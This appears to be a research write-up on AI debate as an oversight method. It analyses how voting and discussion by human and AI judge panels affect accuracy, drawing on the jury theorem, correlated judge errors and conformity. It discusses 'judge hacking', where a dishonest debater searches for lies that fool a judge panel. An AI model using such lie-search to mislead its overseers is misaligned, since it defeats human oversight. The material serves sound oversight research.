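
Carro and colleagues calculated their voting results for people from panels that never met. They grouped participants from three of their experiments who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three, then worked out how each panel would have voted from the answers its members gave before any discussion. For the weighted vote, they also used the members' confidence ratings.

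| | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote (same groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Single judges in the same three experiments (324 people) | 48.5% | 58.6% |

Both kinds of vote improved by 19.4 points, more than single judges did in any of the experiments. The improvement was significant (p = .028), but that test compares the groups before and after the debate, so it shows that debate helped but not whether voting did.

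Most of the gain came from individuals changing their minds. Of the 216 people in the groups, 43 corrected a wrong answer and 15 reversed a right one, a net gain of 28 people, or 13 points. The remaining 6 points are what the jury theorem would predict for judges whose accuracy starts below 50% and ends above it. The paper does not give these people's individual accuracy, but if it rose from about 45% to about 58%, independent votes would take groups of three from about 43% to about 62%, very close to the observed results. Pooling therefore enlarged the gain partly by lowering the groups' starting accuracy.

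For developers, the final accuracy matters more. Majority voting ended 4 points above single judges, and weighted voting 7 points above. With 72 groups, each voting figure has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. In one of the three experiments, single judges scored 63.0% after the debate. The evidence for weighting votes is even weaker, because the weighted vote was right in 47 groups and the simple majority in 45.

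The results look quite different when the groups are split by what most of their members believed about the general topic, such as whether exascale computers exist:

| General belief | Groups right after the debate (majority vote) | Single judges right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 30 of 36 (83%) | 127 of 181 (70%) |
| False | 15 of 36 (42%) | 63 of 143 (44%) |

Voting did better than single judges in groups where most members held the true belief, but no better and perhaps slightly worse where most held the false one. Weighting votes by confidence added one correct verdict in each row. There are few groups, and many must have included people with both beliefs, but the jury theorem predicts this pattern.

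The 62.5% therefore also depends on who was in the sample. Carro and colleagues kept the two beliefs roughly balanced, and half of the 72 groups had a majority with the true belief. Randomly chosen judges would reflect the population instead. If 80% of people held the false belief, about 90% of random groups of three would have a majority that held it. At the rates in the table, random groups of three would be right about 46% of the time, compared with 49% for single judges. This is a rough projection from small numbers, and it probably overstates the groups' accuracy, because more of the groups with a false-belief majority would have three members with that belief instead of two.

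### AI panels with a right or wrong majority

With AI judges, Carro and colleagues could choose which belief most members of a voting panel had. Every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4 with either the true or the false general belief in its system prompt. Panels of three were split two to one, and panels of seven were split four to three. Each debate went to two panels that differed only in one member's belief, so the majority had the true belief on one panel and the false belief on the other.

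The researchers also built mixed panels, drawing each member at random from five commercial models and giving it invented demographic traits such as a religion and a political affiliation. They used these panels only to study discussion, so all the voting results come from copies of one model.

| Panel | Belief of the majority | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges, majority vote | True | 88.9% | 95.5% |
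| | False | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| | Both combined | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Seven judges, majority vote | True | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| | False | 16.7% | 20.7% |
| | Both combined | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| Three judges, weighted vote | True | 88.9% | 95.5% |
| | False | 16.2% | 15.2% |
| | Both combined | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| Seven judges, weighted vote | True | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| | False | 44.4% | 42.9% |
| | Both combined | 63.1% | 62.1% |

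None of the changes in the combined rows is significant, nor are the differences in final accuracy between three and seven judges. Most of the combined figures are close to 50% by design, because half the panels had a false majority and panels usually voted for the belief most of their members held. After the debate, three-judge panels were right 95.5% of the time with a true majority and 12.1% with a false one. Changing one judge's assigned belief therefore changed the verdict in at least 83% of debates.

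Four more judges probably added little because the panels contained few separate opinions. The researchers ran Claude at a setting that makes its replies nearly repeatable, so two copies with the same belief usually give the same answer after reading the same debate. A panel of seven is therefore almost like two judges, one with four votes and the other with three.

The seven-judge weighted vote is the exception. Before the debate, weighting raised the accuracy of panels with a false majority from 16.7% to 44.4%, but lowered it by about 7 points in panels with a true majority. For the AI panels, Carro and colleagues adjusted the confidence scores before counting them, and they think this let a confident minority outweigh the majority more often. In a panel with a false majority, the minority holds the true belief, and when Claude judged debates alone, it started out slightly more confident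 in the true belief than in the false one (86.6 against 82.8), perhaps because the true belief agreed with what it had learned in training. Judges may have no such knowledge on the questions for which developers most need debate. The debate did not improve the weighted vote, whose accuracy went from 63.1% to 62.1%.

The confidence scores also show a version of Koriat's problem. Across all the AI panels, judges were about 10 points more confident when their answer matched their assigned belief, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from judges with the true belief, the right answer had the higher confidence 83% to 89% of the time, depending on the protocol. Among judges with the false belief, the figure was only 10% to 37%. Judges that reached the right answer despite a false belief were unsure of it, so a vote weighted by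 confidence counts their verdicts for less.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

The jury theorem assumes that one judge's mistake gives no hint about another's. Researchers measure how far judges depart from this with a correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they all fail on the same questions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* uses a model in which each question has its own chance of being judged correctly. These chances average *p*, and a higher ρ means that more of them lie close to 0 or 1. For three judges, the model works out to:

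P(majority is right) = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) × (1 − ρ)² / (1 + ρ)

The middle term is the gain from voting with independent judges, and the last factor shrinks it. For judges who are each right 60% of the time:

| Correlation between errors | Majority of three is right | Majority of seven is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.3 | 61.8% | 63.0% |
| 0.7 | 60.3% | 60.4% |
| 0.95 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

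Repeated votes from one AI model fall near the bottom of this table. The same study asked models several times, with some randomness, which of two responses was better. On a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, the correlation between a model's errors across repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Predictions for such panels based on independent errors were typically off by about 8 points, and taking the correlation into account reduced that to less than 1 point. Panels that mixed models from different companies also did worse than independent judges would have.

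Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, found the same limit with different models on a different task. They tested how well 16 small models could judge whether a student model's solution was correct when given the reference answer. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. They then formed all ten possible three-judge panels from the five best judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, a difference of 0.06 points that is smaller than the measurement error, and the worst scored 88.82%. If the best panel's members had made independent mistakes, it would have scored about 97%.

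Neither of these studies had judges vote on debates between two AI systems, but there is little reason to expect the judges' errors to be less correlated there. All the judges of a debate read the same transcript, so one misleading argument can fool several of them at once.

People also make the same mistakes as each other. In the detective debates, judges' accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another. A majority vote of seven independent judges with those success rates would have been right about 90% of the time on the first story and 11% on the second.

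### Choosing judges with different blind spots

If shared errors are the problem, developers could look for judges who don't share them. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes "debate-by-jury", in which juries of people oversee debates, as a partial remedy for judge hacking. If jurors' errors are relatively unrelated, a lie that fools one will often fail with the others, but if the jurors share a bias, pooling their verdicts can make the error worse. A 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, makes the theoretical case for juries. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper leaves open how well calibrated jurors' confidence needs to be, how diverse juries should be, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether to mix people with AI judges.

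A vote could be harder to fool if the judges have different blind spots. Suppose, for illustration, that any given lie has a 10% chance of hitting each judge's blind spot, independently of the other judges. It then fools a majority of three judges 2.8% of the time and a majority of seven 0.3% of the time. If all the judges have the same blind spots, it fools the majority 10% of the time, however many judges there are.

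A trained debater can also search for a lie that works. With 100 lies to choose from, it would almost certainly find one that fools a single judge. The chance would be 94% against a panel of three independent judges and 24% against seven. So a larger panel helps much more against an opponent who can search, provided that the judges' blind spots differ. Carro and colleagues' debaters had to defend assigned statements, so the voting results above don't measure protection against this kind of search.

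Judges with unrelated errors are harder to find than people or models that look different. Mixing model families did not make errors independent in the comparison task. Laddha and colleagues note that choosing such judges requires knowing which questions each one gets wrong, and developers can measure this only on questions with known answers.

A more direct method is to choose equal numbers of judges from each side, using their recorded prior beliefs. Developers can see who disagrees without knowing who is right. If *c* is again the share of initially wrong judges that a debate corrects and *r* the share of initially right ones it reverses, the expected share of votes for the truth in a balanced panel is

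(*c* + 1 − *r*) / 2

which is above one half whenever *c* is greater than *r*. The votes of judges who ignore the debate cancel out, and those who change their minds decide the result. With the rates from Carro and colleagues' human experiments (about 35% and 16%), two kinds of question would work out like this:

| Prior beliefs in the population | Votes for the truth, random judges | Votes for the truth, balanced judges |
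|---|---|---|
| 80% wrong | 45% | 60% |
| 80% right | 74% | 60% |

Balancing would make a panel likely to reach the right verdict, instead of the wrong one, on questions that most people get wrong. But it would shrink the correct majority on questions that most people get right, because half the judges would start with the unpopular mistaken belief. Developers can't tell which kind of question they have, so they would have to decide how much accuracy on ordinary questions to give up for protection against popular falsehoods. The calculation assumes that debate would change the minds of people who firmly hold a popular false belief as often as it changed the minds of Carro and colleagues' judges, whose beliefs were weak.

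## Letting judges discuss before they decide

Discussion lets one judge supply a fact that the others lack, whereas a vote only adds up the opinions they already hold. Suppose two of three judges believe supersonic airliners never existed, and the third once saw a Concorde in a museum. The third judge would lose a vote two to one. In a discussion, that judge can mention the museum, and the other two may drop an assumption that the honest debater couldn't talk them out of.

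The third judge could also give in. Someone who is outnumbered may conclude that they misread the debate, or may just want to finish. These two possibilities lead to very different verdicts. For panels of three whose members are independently right with the probability in the first column:

| Each judge is right | Verdict is right if the minority always yields | Verdict is right if one right judge always convinces the others |
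|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 65.7% |

If the minority always yields, discussion produces the same verdict as a majority vote but takes longer. Discussion corrects most of the majority's mistakes if one correct judge is enough to persuade the others. It can also spread a lie, because a judge who believed the dishonest debater may repeat the argument when the honest debater is no longer there to answer it.

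### Crowds that estimate numbers

The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment at a 2015 TEDx event in Buenos Aires. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer, before everyone answered all eight again alone.

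The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Averages on the four undiscussed questions improved by less than 3%, so a second chance to think doesn't explain this. The groups also did better than seven simple formulas for combining their members' first answers, including one that favoured confident members. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 students, the students mostly reported that they had shared arguments and reasoned together, rating this explanation 7.7 out of 10 on average. They rated averaging their estimates 5 or less.

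However, one group's answer was not significantly better than the average of five first answers. The clear advantage appeared only when the researchers combined three or more groups. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so averaging across groups cancelled more of the error. For debate, this suggests using several small panels that don't talk to each other, which takes more judges than a single panel.

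Unlike questions about the Eiffel Tower, those in *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) were on subjects that divide people, such as how much unemployment changed under President Obama. The two online experiments had 2,240 participants, according to the news site Inverse. Each group contained only Democrats or only Republicans, and participants could revise their estimates after seeing the other members' answers. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) reports that individual estimates became 35% more accurate. The two parties' estimates also moved closer together, although neither party saw the other's.

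These participants exchanged numbers without reasons, and averaging numbers can partly cancel their errors. If the true figure is 50 and three people guess 30, 60 and 75, they are off by 18 on average. If they all move to their average of 55, they are off by only 5. Debate judges have to choose one answer or the other, so their errors can't cancel in this way. If two of three judges choose the false answer, a judge who moves towards the group moves towards the false answer.

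Even with numerical estimates, the benefit isn't guaranteed. In the 2011 experiment described earlier, the students' answers became more alike and the students grew more confident, but the group became no more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on how the first estimates are spread out and how far the network centres on a few people.

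Judging whether a news story is true is closer to judging a debate. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity*, people more often moved in the right direction when they shared probabilities than when they shared yes/no judgements. This held across political groups. Some of the difference may come from the measurement, since a probability can improve slightly while a yes/no answer can only improve by flipping. Still, a judge who gives Bob a 60% chance of having won tells the other judges more than one who only names Bob as the winner.

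Another difference between debate judges and all these participants is that the judges have read the same transcript. The people in Buenos Aires could each contribute some knowledge of their own, but judges who know only what the debaters told them about a topic may have little to exchange except their impressions. The debaters were also trying to persuade the judges, and one debater was wrong. Becker also pointed out that the partisan participants were motivated to be accurate.

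### People who discussed a debate

Carro and colleagues had 127 people discuss a debate in online chat rooms of two to four. Participants first read the debate and answered alone. During the chat, one of the researchers posted neutral prompts to encourage everyone to take part, then ended the discussion after 3 to 10 minutes. Each person then gave their own final answer. In a separate experiment, 105 people each held a discussion with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. One model's prompt contained the true general belief, and the other's contained the false one. In both experiments, participants didn't know what kind of partner they were talking to.

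| | Before the debate | After the debate | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person with two AI models (people only) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The human groups' improvement, which was not statistically significant, came from the debate. In the discussion, 6 people moved to the right answer and 7 moved away from it. Of the 50 people with a false general belief, 24 were right before the discussion and 24 were right after it. The sample is small, but discussion is unlikely to have a large benefit, because the margin of error runs from about 6 points worse to 5 points better if the participants are treated as independent.

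Discussion may have changed so little partly because many groups already agreed. If each person is right 63% of the time and their answers are independent, about 30% of groups of three and more than half of pairs will agree before discussion starts.

The discussions with AI models produced 9 corrections and 6 reversals, which is not a significant improvement either. With one model on each side, the discussion was close to a second, shorter debate. The AI models did worse after the discussion than after the debate. Those with the true belief rose from 83.7% to 98.8% after the debate, then fell to 88.4% after the discussion. Those with the false belief rose from 22.1% to 32.6%, then fell to 24.4%.

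Discussion raised people's average confidence from 66 to 71 in the human groups and from 71 to 76 in the groups with AI models. Developers who keep only confident verdicts would therefore keep more verdicts after a discussion, with little or no gain in accuracy.

### AI panels and forced agreement

Carro and colleagues also had panels of three or seven AI judges discuss, again with a one-judge majority holding either the true or the false belief. The judges shared their main points in the first round, replied to each other in the second and gave a verdict in the third. The uniform panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while the mixed panels combined different models and demographic profiles.

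Some uniform panels of three had to agree on a single answer. The majority's answer was right in 49.0% of these panels after the debate, but the panel's answer was right in only 44.0% after the discussion (p = .022). All of the net loss came from the 188 panels where most judges held the true belief, of which 174 had the right answer before the discussion and 154 had it afterwards. Panels where most judges held the false belief barely changed, going from 15 right out of 198 to 16.

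The scoring accounts for some of this loss. About 16 panels failed to agree, and the researchers counted them as wrong, which lowered accuracy only where the majority had been right. Giving these panels half a point each would put the final accuracy at about 46%, a loss of 3 points instead of 5. In training, developers could discard debates on which the panel can't agree. Even so, requiring agreement brought no visible benefit.

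Without it, each judge gave a separate final verdict. The table shows the share of judges who were right after the debate and then after the discussion:

| Panel | All panels | Most judges given the true belief | Most judges given the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, uniform | 50.5% → 50.0% | 66.8% → 68.7% | 34.2% → 31.3% |
| Seven, uniform | 50.9% → 48.1% | 57.3% → 56.3% | 44.6% → 39.9% |
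| Three, mixed | 59.5% → 63.1% | 72.1% → 79.3% | 47.0% → 47.0% |
| Seven, mixed | 58.3% → 64.3% | 63.2% → 71.7% | 53.3% → 56.9% |

Of the changes in the "All panels" column, only the improvement in mixed panels of seven was significant after correction (p = .006).

### Giving way to the majority

Average accuracy barely changed for uniform panels of three, but it changed considerably within each group of judges. Judges with the false belief went from 3.9% right to 15.3%, while judges with the true belief fell from 97.1% to 84.7%. Both groups moved towards the view held by most of their panel. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out because there were equal numbers of true and false majorities. They would not cancel out on a real question where most judges share a false belief.

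The switching rates show the same thing. In uniform panels of three, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

A judge can reasonably yield to a majority if the other judges are competent and reached their views separately, because their agreement is then evidence. Agreement between copies of one model is much weaker evidence. Discussion can favour the truth even when most judges start out wrong, if judges hold out more often when they are right.

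| Panel | Right minority judges who switched to the wrong answer | Wrong minority judges who switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three, mixed | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven, mixed | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, minority judges with the right answer gave way more often than those with the wrong one, even though they had been slightly more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that the false view may have been more persuasive, which would count against the original premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also suggest that judges may have committed more firmly to the false belief. The gap in panels of three was not significant even before correction (p = .14), so it is weak evidence that wrong answers tend to win, though better evidence that the truth had no large advantage.

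### Why the mixed panels improved

The best results for discussion came from the mixed panels, particularly the panels of seven, which improved even when most of their judges had the false belief. The most obvious of at least four explanations is that different models notice different things and can correct each other.

Mixed panels started out more accurate, with 61.3% of judges right before the debate in panels of seven, compared with 50.5% in uniform ones. Carro and colleagues therefore compared how much each kind of panel changed, but this doesn't fully correct for the different starting points. If judges move towards the majority, their accuracy rises when the majority is usually right, so a better start can itself produce a bigger improvement. But this effect wouldn't explain why minority judges who were right held out better than those who were wrong.

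The models in the mix also respond differently to debate. When they judged alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o corrected false beliefs more often than Claude did, and they may be easier to correct in a discussion too. A uniform panel of Gemini judges might have improved just as much, but the researchers ran uniform panels only with Claude.

Finally, the demographic profiles may have weakened the instilled beliefs. Judges with the false belief followed it least often in the mixed panels. The experiment changed the models and the profiles together, so it can't show which mattered.

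Carro and colleagues did not test voting with the mixed panels, so it is also unclear whether those panels needed to talk. If seven independent judges were each right 58.3% of the time, their majority verdict would be right about 68% of the time, compared with the 64.3% of judges who were right after discussion. Real judges share some of their errors, so a vote would probably gain less, but it might still do as well as discussion with less effort.

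Discussion also made the AI judges' confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. After discussion in uniform panels, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 44% and 48% of the time, for the two panel sizes. In mixed panels, the figures were 59% and 61%. Developers who weight votes by confidence would do better to record it before the judges talk.

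### Testing discussion on its own

The Alignment Project lists as an open question whether alignment improves when human raters discuss their preferences before rating an AI system's output. For debate, the missing comparison is between groups that discuss a debate and groups whose members spend the same time rereading it alone. Each judge would record a private verdict first, so the independent votes would still be available if discussion turned out to be harmful.

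Researchers could learn most from groups that disagree, so they could use the private verdicts to form groups of three in which two judges chose one answer and one chose the other. The lone judge would be right in half the groups and wrong in the rest. If 30% of wrong lone judges changed their minds but only 15% of right ones did, detecting the difference reliably would take about 120 groups of each kind, or 720 people. Researchers could also tell some groups to exchange reasons before revealing their verdicts, which would make it harder for lone judges to switch just because they were outnumbered.
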